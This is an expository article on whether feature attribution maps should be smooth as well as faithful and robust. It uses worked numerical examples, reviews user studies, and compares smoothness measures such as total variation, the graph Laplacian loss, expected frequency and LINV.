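# Smoothness as a third requirement on feature attributions, with faithfulness and robustness

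## Attribution maps and the three properties asked of them

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its effect on that output. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, the time steps of a recording or the entries on a loan application. The full list of scores is an attribution map. For an image, the scores have the same layout as the pixels, so a program can draw them as a picture, usually a heat map.

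People use these maps as evidence about a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a network's prediction. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant its principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to pick those reasons by their attribution scores. A map that misdescribes the model would mislead both the doctor and the applicant. A map might also mislead them if it changes completely when the input hardly changes, or if it is so speckled that nobody can make out a pattern. Researchers have defined faithfulness, robustness and smoothness to address these problems.

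### The input gradient and some common methods

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input feature. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 10 for the input (2, 5). Raising the first feature by 0.01 changes the output to 2.01 × 5 = 10.05, an increase five times as large. Raising the second by 0.01 instead gives 2 × 5.01 = 10.02, an increase twice as large. The input gradient at (2, 5) is therefore (5, 2). A neural network has many more features, but software can compute all of their rates in a single backward pass.

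A gradient describes only very small changes around the input, so it can be a poor summary. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient maps of photographs are also noisy, with bright pixels scattered in places that seem meaningless to people. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel while changing a photograph's pixel values very slightly in a random direction. The picture looked the same throughout and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They did not know beforehand whether the speckle in such maps reflects how the network classifies the image or comes from something more superficial. Much of the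 case for or against smoothness depends on the answer, because smoothing a map hides something real if the speckle reflects how the network classifies the image, and loses little otherwise.

Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of one input. Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, starts at a baseline input such as a black image, accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the input, and multiplies each total by how far the feature has moved. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. For the product above, with (0, 0) as the baseline, it gives (5, 5), which sums to 10. The scores depend on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply the method to the same product at (1, 1) and get (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0,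 1) from (1, 0).

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard older design for images. It weights each channel of a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, then sums the weighted channels. Enlarging the result to the size of the image produces smooth patches rather than speckle. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), can explain any classifier without gradients. It queries the model at points around the input and fits a simple model to the outputs, typically a linear one whose coefficients become the scores.

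### Faithfulness, robustness and smoothness

These methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Choosing between such maps requires criteria. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues build maps to satisfy three criteria at once in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), which appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

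A map is faithful when it accurately reflects what the model computes, but measures of faithfulness disagree. Tadesse and colleagues mainly measure it by the distance between the map and the input gradient. On this measure, the input gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, and any change to it, including smoothing, makes the map less faithful. The score of zero at x = 2 in the flat example is therefore perfectly faithful on this measure, but it fails badly on one that requires the scores to add up to the change from the baseline.

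Shanklin and colleagues show that each of three established faithfulness measures can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the other two. One of the three, sufficiency, measures how well the output is preserved when only the features in the explanation are kept. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the output drops when those features are deleted. Suppose a model answers yes when features a and b are both present, or when c and d are both present, and the input has all four. The explanation {a, b} does perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because c and d still produce a yes without a and b. The explanation {a, c} does the reverse. Neither explanation is wrong about the model, so calling a map "more faithful" means little without naming the measure.

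An attribution map is robust if it changes little when a similar input replaces the original. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) measures the lack of robustness by taking nearby data points that get the same prediction and recording the maximum or average distance between their maps and the original map. Robustness matters because people carry explanations over from one case to the next. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues at Harvard, adds the danger of tampering. An invisible change to a medical image could shift the map away from a tumour without changing the diagnosis. But more robustness is not always better. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust but useless, and if the model's behaviour changes quickly from one input to the next, a faithful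 map has to change quickly too.

Smoothness is a property of a single map, and is high when similar or neighbouring features, such as adjacent pixels or successive time steps, get similar scores. Its definition must include a rule for which features count as similar; for images, Tadesse and colleagues suggest using the distance between two pixels. Given that rule, one can calculate a map's smoothness without knowing anything about the model it explains.

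Robustness and smoothness are different properties, although both require small differences. Two images of three pixels each can show this. With brightness measured from mid-grey, image A is (0.01, 0, 0) and image B is (−0.01, 0, 0), and no viewer could tell them apart. The table gives the input gradients of two simple models at both images.

| Model | Map of image A | Map of image B | Robust? | Smooth? |
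|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₂ | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | yes | no |
| 2·\|x₁ + x₂ + x₃\| | (2, 2, 2) | (−2, −2, −2) | no | yes |

The first model depends only on the middle pixel. Its map is the same for both images, so it is as robust as possible, but the score jumps by 6 between neighbouring pixels. The second model uses the absolute value of the total brightness. All three scores are equal within each of its maps, but every score flips sign between two images that look identical and produce the same output, 0.02. All four maps are exact gradients, so they are all faithful on the gradient measure.

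The first model is also linear. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a single map can be both faithful and robust for every input, but that map may not be smooth. A smooth map of 6x₂ has to credit the outer pixels with influence they do not have, or credit the middle pixel with less than it has. Tadesse and colleagues observe that an explanation can be best on faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity all at once only if the model has constant gradients. This example shows that constant gradients are not enough for smoothness.

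### Two meanings of "smooth"

Many papers use the word "smooth" for a map that changes slowly as the input changes, which is robustness. Bhatt and colleagues speak of a "smoother explanation function that varies slowly as inputs are perturbed". Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, test "smoothing" methods as a defence against the manipulation of explanations. One such method, the β-smoothing in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), rounds the sharp corners in a network's activation functions so that the gradient changes less abruptly from one input to the next. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* also deals with how fast the model's gradient can change. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing to certify pixels as top-scoring, and measures robustness by the share of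 pixels certified.

Other authors use "smoothness" to mean similarity between neighbouring scores within one map. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025), for example, uses the word for a penalty on differences between adjacent pixels. The quickest way to tell which sense a paper uses is to check what its formula subtracts. A formula that subtracts one input's map from another's measures robustness, while one that subtracts the scores of two features in the same map measures smoothness.

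SmoothGrad's name can cause the same confusion. The method averages each pixel's gradient over noisy copies of the image and never mixes the scores of neighbouring pixels. Applied to the model 6x₂, it returns (0, 6, 0), which is as spiky as before. Applied to the second model in the table, with noise much larger than 0.01, it averages over positive and negative totals that occur about equally often. The result is close to (0, 0, 0) for both images, which fixes the lack of robustness. Tadesse and colleagues say that SmoothGrad improves robustness but does not achieve smoothness, though they support the second claim with only a visual comparison on a couple of photographs. Smilkov and colleagues, who also judged by eye, found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients. Both can be right, because averaging may happen to remove jumps between neighbours in a real photograph even though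 the method isn't designed to do so.

### How smoothness joined the list

The idea that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores goes back at least to SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by suggesting training a network with a penalty on large differences between the derivatives at neighbouring pixels, to make its maps more spatially coherent. The best-known lists of properties for attributions did not include this one.

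In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues asked for low sensitivity (high robustness), high faithfulness and low complexity. They wanted low complexity because people cannot process much information at once, and they measured it by entropy. They divided the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values, then took the entropy of the resulting shares. The entropy is zero when one feature has the whole total and highest when all features have equal shares. By this measure, (0, 6, 0) is as simple as a map can be and (2, 2, 2) is as complex as a three-pixel map can be, although (2, 2, 2) is the smoother of the two.

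Entropy also does not depend on where the scores are in the map. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that scrambling a map's pixels into salt-and-pepper noise leaves such measures unchanged. The maps (6, 6, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 6, 0) have the same entropy, but the first has one jump between neighbours and the second has three. Requiring low complexity therefore cannot replace requiring smoothness.

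In the Harvard survey, Subhash and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, followed up their citations, and found that almost every property with a mathematical definition fell into one of four classes: robustness, faithfulness, complexity and homogeneity. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good for different groups of people, for example equally faithful for women and men. They had no separate class for smoothness. Of the ideas that might have gone into one, they treated the averaging of explanations as a way to achieve robustness and put the visual clarity of an image map under complexity.

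Weiwei Pan and Finale Doshi-Velez, who co-wrote that survey, later worked on the paper by Tadesse and colleagues, which does treat smoothness as a separate property. The paper also calls it "internal robustness", because its formula has the same form as the one for robustness, with pairs of features in place of pairs of inputs. For the harder version of their problem, where requests for explanations arrive one at a time, Tadesse and colleagues optimised faithfulness, robustness and smoothness together. They added complexity as a fourth property only where all the inputs were known in advance. Their source for smoothness is Ajalloeian and colleagues, whose stated subject is smoothing as protection against manipulation, so there is rather little precedent for treating smoothness as a separate property.

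Smoothness is "third" only in this grouping, which does not reflect a settled ranking. Other papers use different properties in its place. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) lists sparsity with robustness and faithfulness, *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) lists complexity and agreement with a known correct answer, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) again uses sparsity, with stability and faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey's catalogue of seventeen axioms includes two on stability under changes of input and none on smoothness. The closest axiom is symmetry, which gives two features equal scores if they have equal values and the model treats them interchangeably. Smoothness requires similar scores for neighbouring pixels even when the model treats them quite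 differently.

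## Deciding whether a map should be smooth

People who ask for a smooth map accept that it may be less faithful, usually because they want it to be easier to read or less affected by accidents of training. Whether this is sensible depends on what causes the speckle in the unsmoothed map and what the reader wants to find out.

### Reasons for asking

A map of scattered pixels is hard to read. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, hold that an explanation must be simple for people to understand it, and that a simple image map is a smooth one. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, point out that a pixel means little on its own.

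Two user studies from 2026 found that people like maps made of regions. For *ShapBPT* (2026), a method that scores regions of an image instead of pixels, 20 people saw a photograph beside four unnamed maps and ranked the maps from most to least helpful. They tended to prefer the maps that followed the image's own regions, and said these looked clear and crisp. The researchers call the study small and preliminary. Prabhakaran and colleagues, whose method scores whole shapes such as small circles or long thin structures, also report that users preferred their maps to standard ones. Both studies measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them understand the model.

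A smoothness requirement also doesn't quite produce crisp regions. Suppose the first three of six pixels in a row belong to a dog's ear, and a region-based map scores them (4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0). Replacing each score with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour gives (4, 4, 3, 1, 0, 0). The largest jump falls from 4 to 2, so the map is smoother, but some of the ear's score has moved onto the background. Anyone who prefers crisp regions therefore has a reason to count two pixels as similar when they belong to the same region, not merely when they are close together.

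Neighbouring pixels also carry nearly the same information, so very different scores for them can look arbitrary. Suppose two adjacent pixels, x₁ and x₂, are equally bright in every training photograph. The models 6x₂, 3x₁ + 3x₂ and 103x₁ − 97x₂ then give the same output on all of these photographs, but their input gradients are (0, 6), (3, 3) and (103, −97). Because the models fit the photographs equally well, which one training produces may depend on chance. Averaging the two scores gives (3, 3) in all three cases. This preserves the sum of the scores, which determines the output when the pixels are equally bright, and removes the difference between them, which has no effect on it.

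The argument only works for inputs like the training photographs. If someone raises x₁ alone by 0.01, the first model's output stays at 3, while the second's rises to 3.03 and the third's to 4.03. The scores (103, −97) correctly show that an invisible change can shift the third model's output by a third. Smoothing hides this sensitivity, which matters little to a user who wants to know how the model handles ordinary photographs, but a user worried about tampering needs to see it.

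The remaining argument is that rapid variation comes from the way networks are built. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, which means its gradient is constant within each small piece of the input space and jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Suppose that, as one pixel gets brighter, the output rises at a rate of 11 for the first 0.01, falls at a rate of 9 for the next 0.01, and keeps alternating. The gradient is always 11 or −9, which is exact within each piece, but the pieces are too small to matter, and across many of them the output rises at an average rate of 1.

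Bacha and George (2025) use SmoothGrad for this reason in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They consider the abrupt changes often meaningless, but they also write that nobody is certain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or the limits of the method. Strictly, their argument supports robustness, because kinks make the maps of two nearly identical images differ. It supports smoothness only if kinks also create differences between neighbouring pixels within one map.

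Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks that differed only in how rounded the corner of the ReLU function was, using three image datasets, one of them at two sizes. On average, sharper corners led to more rapid variation across the gradient map.

### Reasons for not asking

The same experiment can also count against smoothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the speckle as a sign that the network relies on fine detail, and they cite earlier work in which predictions sometimes depended on individual pixels. They support this interpretation with a theorem for data such as images, where neighbouring features are highly correlated, that links rapid variation across the gradient map to sharp changes in the function the network computes. On this view, a smoothed map explains a smoother model than the one in use.

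This is good evidence about the cause of the speckle but weaker evidence about its importance. According to their proof outline, the link depends on whether sharp changes exist, not on how many there are, so a speckled map doesn't show how often the network's decisions depend on fine detail. The two sides agree that kinks produce speckle but disagree about whether an explanation should include it. An engineer who asks how the network responds to any small change should want it included, but someone who asks which part of a photograph mattered may not.

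Sometimes the evidence in an image lies in fine detail, such as the leaf veins that may identify a plant's family. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a radiologist who worried about maps that shift slightly from one run to the next, because a diagnosis can depend on a very small area of a scan. The same worry applies to a map that spreads the score of a hairline fracture over the surrounding bone.

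A smooth map may also convince people for the wrong reason. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what people expect, whether or not it is faithful to the model. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a map that highlights a neat patch over the animal is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the snow, which people would probably take for a mistake.

For example, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the training images with sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, although the missing square had caused the error. Smoothness was not to blame, since no map could have marked a square that was not in the image. But the example shows that a sensible-looking patch is weak evidence that a map has identified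 the cause of a prediction.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares several ways of training image models so that their explanations focus on the right evidence. Two of these methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. Another could strengthen a model's preference for the foreground while making its explanations less faithful. The researchers conclude that faithfulness must be measured separately because it can't be inferred from plausibility.

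Smoothness could even distort the measurement of plausibility. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models' attention maps with heat maps of where people had looked. The study tried eleven levels of blur, from none to very heavy, so that the results would not depend on how smooth the models' maps were. It chose the best level for each model on some images, then scored the model at that level on others. With this correction, an LSTM, an older type of network, still matched people better than a transformer with the same image encoder in all four comparisons. Anyone who ranks attribution maps by their agreement with human judgements should take a similar precaution, or a method may win only because its maps are blurrier.

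Outside images, features may have no neighbours. In a table of loan applications, age may be next to income only because someone put the columns in that order. Treating correlated columns as similar instead can do harm. If postcode is correlated with ethnicity and the model uses only postcode, smoothing moves part of the postcode's score to ethnicity, and an auditor sees direct discrimination by ethnicity where there is none. If the model uses only ethnicity, smoothing understates that use. Text has an order, but Bacha and George note that words, unlike pixels, usually carry meaning individually. The word "not" may deserve a very different score from the word after it.

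### The reply that every explanation leaves something out

Boggust and colleagues give a general answer to the complaint that smoothing loses information. A complete account of a model would be something like a printout of its weights, which nobody could use. Every attribution method therefore leaves out some information, and what it keeps should depend on the user's task. After reviewing 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations, they propose a standard card summarizing each method by ten attributes, so that users can see what they are choosing.

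Their interviews with nine users and potential users support this view. A computational biologist wanted maps that highlight as few features as possible, because colleagues had to interpret long chains of amino acids by hand. A developer of attribution methods wanted fuller maps, fearing that a minimal one would leave out a spurious feature the model also relied on. Fuller maps can also suit the biologist's field, because some tasks use chains of only nine amino acids and a user can easily read a score for each one.

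The reply shows that losing information does not disqualify a smooth map, but not that smoothing loses the right information. One of the ten attributes is that a map should contain no visual artefacts that make people see a signal where there is none. Speckle can break this rule by suggesting detail that does not matter, and smoothing can break it by colouring in pixels that the model ignores. Smoothness is not one of the ten, so anyone who fills in a card for a smoothed map should add how much smoothing they applied.

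### Evidence from people using the maps

Tadesse and colleagues go further and name a task for which they think smoothness matters more than faithfulness. They list three tasks and say which of two properties they prefer for each.

| Task | Preference |
|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness over low complexity |
| Counterfactual reasoning (what would happen if the input changed) | Robustness over faithfulness |
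| Detecting a model's biases | Smoothness over faithfulness |

They cite *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, for auditing and counterfactual reasoning. They cite an experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), for bias.

Colin and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the 723 who passed checks, about 30 per condition in each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most conditions, a map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. In the tasks with animals, the model was right on half of the images, so people could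 not do well just by recognising the animal.

In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In another, a network sorted leaves into two plant families, apparently by their veins or edges. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Occlusion covers patches a tenth of the image's size, one at a time, and records how the output changes.

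| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Input gradient, without signs | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control: parts of the image that catch the eye | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

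The experiment measured faithfulness, complexity and how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. It did not measure smoothness or vary it on its own. Grad-CAM and Occlusion produce coarse maps, and both helped people discover that the network was using the background. But they also differ from the input gradient in other ways. Grad-CAM, for example, works from a late layer and discards negative evidence, so these results don't show how much of its advantage came from smoothness.

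Their measure of complexity comes closest. They compressed each map as a JPEG and counted smaller files as simpler. Slowly varying pictures compress well, so smooth maps would normally count as simple. In the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful, but this is a correlation across only six methods, and the leaf task gave no clear result.

The leaf task also suggests that any advantage of coarse maps depends on the kind of evidence. The input gradient was among the least useful maps for huskies and wolves but tied for the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues hypothesize that coarse maps suit evidence such as a snowy background, while fine maps suit details such as leaf veins. They propose that the gradient breaks a large important area into many small patches, so people cannot tell whether the network is using the whole area or some pattern among the patches. The gap between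 1.13 and 1.10 for leaves is small, and they report significance only for comparisons with people who had no maps, not between maps.

They also found that maps with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less so. These scores came from deleting or inserting pixels, so the result gives only limited support to the claim by Tadesse and colleagues, who mainly measure faithfulness by distance to the input gradient. The gradient itself, which would be perfect by that measure if its signs had not been removed here, did badly in one task and well in another. The experiment suggests that coarse maps can help people spot a bias towards a large background. It does not establish that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for finding biases in general, and a bias towards a small watermark or a fine texture might call for a fine-grained map.

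None of the maps helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that people needed to know what the network was detecting in the ears or snout, not just which regions it used. If they are right, smoothing the maps would not have helped either.

Nofshin and colleagues varied the properties directly. They invented medical cases about aliens so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Some participants judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis, others whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower a patient's risk score, and others whether a patient would count as healthy. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. One was as faithful as possible, and the other three were as faithful as they could be while also being robust, sparse (with few non-zero scores) or both. After 10 practice cases with answers, participants decided 30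 test cases. Of the 287 people recruited online, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 participants per condition.

In the forbidden-trait task, the faithful explanations beat all three alternatives, which supports the entry on auditing. Participants tended to learn that they only had to check whether the trait's score was exactly zero. Smoothing would defeat this strategy, because it would give an unused feature part of the score of any feature that counted as similar to it.

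The entry on counterfactual reasoning has weaker support. Across all participants, those given robust explanations did significantly better only than those given sparse ones. They outperformed those given faithful explanations only among the higher-scoring half of participants, which the researchers selected using the same scores they were comparing. Many people given robust explanations also did well by ignoring them and learning the pattern from the practice cases. The researchers suggest that explanations that never change are easy to ignore.

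None of this tests smoothness, since an alien's glow and pulse are not neighbouring features. The same design could test it by using an image model and maps that are equally faithful but differ in smoothness. The user studies of 2026 did not do this. *ShapBPT* and *MorphoSHAP* report preferences, and the 65 participants in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* rated how sufficient and trustworthy the maps seemed, not how well they understood the model.

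### When to ask for smoothness

The evidence is too thin for firm rules, but it supports some working advice:

- Ask for a smooth or coarse map to find out which large object or area an image model relies on, for example when checking whether it uses the background. If the edges of objects matter, count pixels as similar only within a region.
- Do not smooth if the evidence may be small or fine, such as a crack, a leaf vein or a texture, or if the worry is that someone could tamper with the input.
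- Do not smooth when auditing whether a model uses a particular feature. The auditor needs to be able to trust a score of zero.
- For counterfactual questions, consider robustness first. Smoothness within one map does not ensure that the map will still hold after the input changes.
- For recordings, smoothing over time makes sense if the pattern of interest lasts for many time steps, but not if it could be a single spike.
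- For tables, leave the scores alone unless there is a good reason to call two columns similar, such as the same quantity measured in successive months. For text, do not assume that adjacent words deserve similar scores.
- When a program learns a map as a mask over the image, smoothness has a separate use as a guard against artificial patterns.

It is best to show the smooth and unsmoothed maps side by side, and to state how much smoothing was applied, when nobody knows beforehand whether the evidence is coarse or fine, or when the reader will make an important decision from the map. A bright patch in the smooth map may come from many similar scores or from a single extreme one. An empty patch may contain large positive and negative scores that cancelled out, as the scores (103, −97) nearly do. Only the unsmoothed map lets the reader tell these cases apart.

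## Choosing a measure of smoothness

Anyone who smooths a map should report how smooth it becomes, but the available measures give different results. For most image maps, total variation is a sensible default, because it penalises speckle but allows sharp edges. The smoothness loss is better if scores should change gradually. Expected frequency is useful for comparing networks or methods over many images. The LINV measures estimate noise, which is not quite the opposite of smoothness.

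The table shows three of these measures for four maps of a single row of six pixels. The scores in each map add up to 18.

| Map | Scores | Total variation | Smoothness loss | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | (6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 72 | 0.10 |
| Alternating | (6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0) | 30 | 360 | 0.25 |
| Ramp | (6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 16 | 0.08 |
| Flat | (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

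### The smoothness loss

Tadesse and colleagues take every pair of features, square the difference between their scores, and multiply it by a weight for how similar the two features are. For one map with scores φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and weights sᵢⱼ:

smoothness loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ (φᵢ − φⱼ)²

The double sum counts each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). In the table, adjacent pixels have weight 1 and all other pairs have weight 0. The block has one jump of 6, so its loss is 2 × 6² = 72. The ramp has four steps of 1 and one of 2, so its loss is 2 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 16.

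Both maps fall from 6 to 0, but squaring makes one large step add more to the smoothness loss than several small ones, so gradual change gives a lower loss. This is misleading if the network relies on an object with a clear outline, because a blurred patch will have a lower loss than one that stops at the outline.

The loss also has a matrix form, which uses the graph Laplacian, L. This is a square table with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one feature's weights, and every other entry is the weight for that pair with a minus sign. For the six pixels:

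```
L =   1  −1   0   0   0   0
     −1   2  −1   0   0   0
      0  −1   2  −1   0   0
      0   0  −1   2  −1   0
      0   0   0  −1   2  −1
      0   0   0   0  −1   1
```

Multiplying L by the block map gives (0, 0, 6, −6, 0, 0), which is non-zero only on either side of the edge. Multiplying each entry by its score and adding the results gives φᵀLφ = 36. As *Network Topology Inference from Smooth Signals Under Partial Observability* (2024) sets out, φᵀLφ is half the double sum, so the smoothness loss is 2φᵀLφ, or 72.

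Papers differ on whether to include this factor of 2. *Learning Time-Varying Graph Signals via Koopman* (2025) counts each pair once, which would give 36 for the block. The factor never changes which of two maps is smoother, but anyone who copies a penalty strength from another paper should check which version that paper uses.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them. For an image, with φᵢ,ⱼ as the score in row i and column j:

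total variation = Σ ( |φᵢ,ⱼ − φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁| )

The block and the ramp both have a total variation of 6, because the total fall is the same whether it happens in one step or five. The alternating map changes by 6 five times, so it scores 30. Total variation thus penalises the repeated ups and downs of speckle but tolerates a single sharp edge. This is one reason researchers often use it as a penalty when a program learns a mask over an image.

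*The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) treats total variation and the Laplacian form as members of one family, with exponents 1 and 2. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, connect each with a belief about the differences between scores. Total variation corresponds to a Laplace distribution, in which most differences are close to zero but a few may be large, as with objects against a background. The Laplacian form, which squares the differences, corresponds to a Gaussian distribution, in which very large differences are much rarer, so it suits quantities that change gradually.

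Total variation cannot distinguish a crisp edge from a wide blur, so it does not detect when a method smears an object's score over its surroundings. It also depends on an edge's direction. The formula adds vertical and horizontal differences, so an edge at 45 degrees counts about 1.4 times as much as a horizontal edge of the same length.

### Relaxing the penalty at the edges of the image

If a map should follow the outlines of objects, a jump in the scores is more acceptable where the image itself changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, use a structure-aware total variation for this. Their attribution method follows a learned path from random noise to the image, and they wanted to check whether its maps were spatially coherent. At each pixel, they multiply the local jump in the map by a factor that shrinks as the local change in the image grows:

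structure-aware total variation = Σ (jump in the map) × exp(−10 × change in the image)

Suppose the first three of the six pixels have brightness 0.2 and the others 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor at the edge is exp(−6), or about 0.0025. The block's only jump is at this edge, so its total drops from 6 to about 0.015. The ramp's total is about 4 and the alternating map's is about 24, because most of their jumps are elsewhere. The map (6, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose patch ends one pixel too early, still has a total of 6.

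The measure can mislead in textured areas. If neighbouring pixels in an animal's fur differ by 0.3 in brightness, the factor is about 0.05, so the measure penalizes speckle there a twentieth as much as it would against a clear sky. The result also depends on the brightness scale. With values from 0 to 255, a difference of one grey level would almost remove the penalty.

A flat map still gets the best possible score, zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report an edge alignment score, which averages the strength of the image's edges, giving more weight to places where the map changes more. In the example, the block gets 0.6, the alternating map 0.12 and the flat map 0. But neither measure involves the network, so a map that traced the outlines in a photograph would do well on both even if the network used none of those outlines. Zhang and colleagues call structure-aware total variation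 a diagnostic and interpret it alongside tests that delete high-scoring pixels.

### Expected frequency

A Fourier transform splits a map into waves. The slowest wave rises and falls once across the image, while the fastest alternates from one pixel to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues square the size of each wave to get its power, average the power over all directions, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. The expected frequency is the average frequency, weighted by these shares:

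expected frequency = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is a frequency and S(ω) is its share of the power. The alternating map is a constant 3 plus a wave that alternates between +3 and −3 at the fastest possible rate, half a cycle per pixel. The constant and the wave have equal power, so the expected frequency is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 cycles per pixel.

Without the constant part, the alternating map gets 0.50, the ramp 0.22 and the block 0.20, so the ramp is no longer smoother than the block. This is because the transform treats the row as a loop, which puts the ramp's last score, 0, next to its first score, 6, and creates a jump as large as the block's. Small differences in expected frequency between maps are therefore unreliable, and a comparison should treat the constant part the same way throughout.

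A high expected frequency does not always mean that a map is speckled. Sharp outlines also produce high frequencies, and Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that some peaks in their spectra come from networks relying on the edges of objects. A map with a single bright pixel can have a similar expected frequency to a map of random static, because the pixel's power is spread evenly over all frequencies, as the static's is on average.

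### The LINV noise measures

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients called ERIG, along with two measures of noise in a map. Both come from methods for estimating the noise in ordinary images. LINV stands for log-inverse noise variance:

LINV = −log₁₀(noise variance)

Higher values mean a cleaner map, and each extra point means a tenth of the variance.

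The first version, LINV-C, slides a small filter over the map:

```
 1  −2   1
−2   4  −2
 1  −2   1
```

At each position, the filter multiplies the nine scores by its weights and adds the results. The estimated noise variance is the average square of these sums, divided by 36. The squared weights add up to 36, so for purely random, independent noise the estimate equals the true variance on average.

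On a checkerboard of 6s and 0s, every sum is 48 or −48, so the noise variance is 48²/36 = 64. Stacking six copies of the alternating map as rows gives vertical stripes instead. The weights in each column of the filter add up to zero, so every sum is now zero. LINV-C therefore measures no noise in the stripes, although the total variation of the six rows is 180. It also doesn't penalise a straight vertical or horizontal edge. LINV-C is suitable for detecting random speckle, but not for checking that neighbouring scores are similar.

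The second version, LINV-P, cuts the map into small patches and finds the main patterns the patches share. It removes the strongest patterns one by one until the mean and median variance of the remaining patterns are equal, and takes that value as the noise variance. The two versions ranked methods similarly in the tests.

LINV is appealing partly because it might substitute for measuring robustness directly, with less computation. Testing robustness on 100 images with 50 altered copies each can take a million gradient calculations for a method like Integrated Gradients, whereas LINV needs only one map per image. Across 36 combinations of network and method, LINV's rank correlation with two robustness measures was 0.91 to 0.93.

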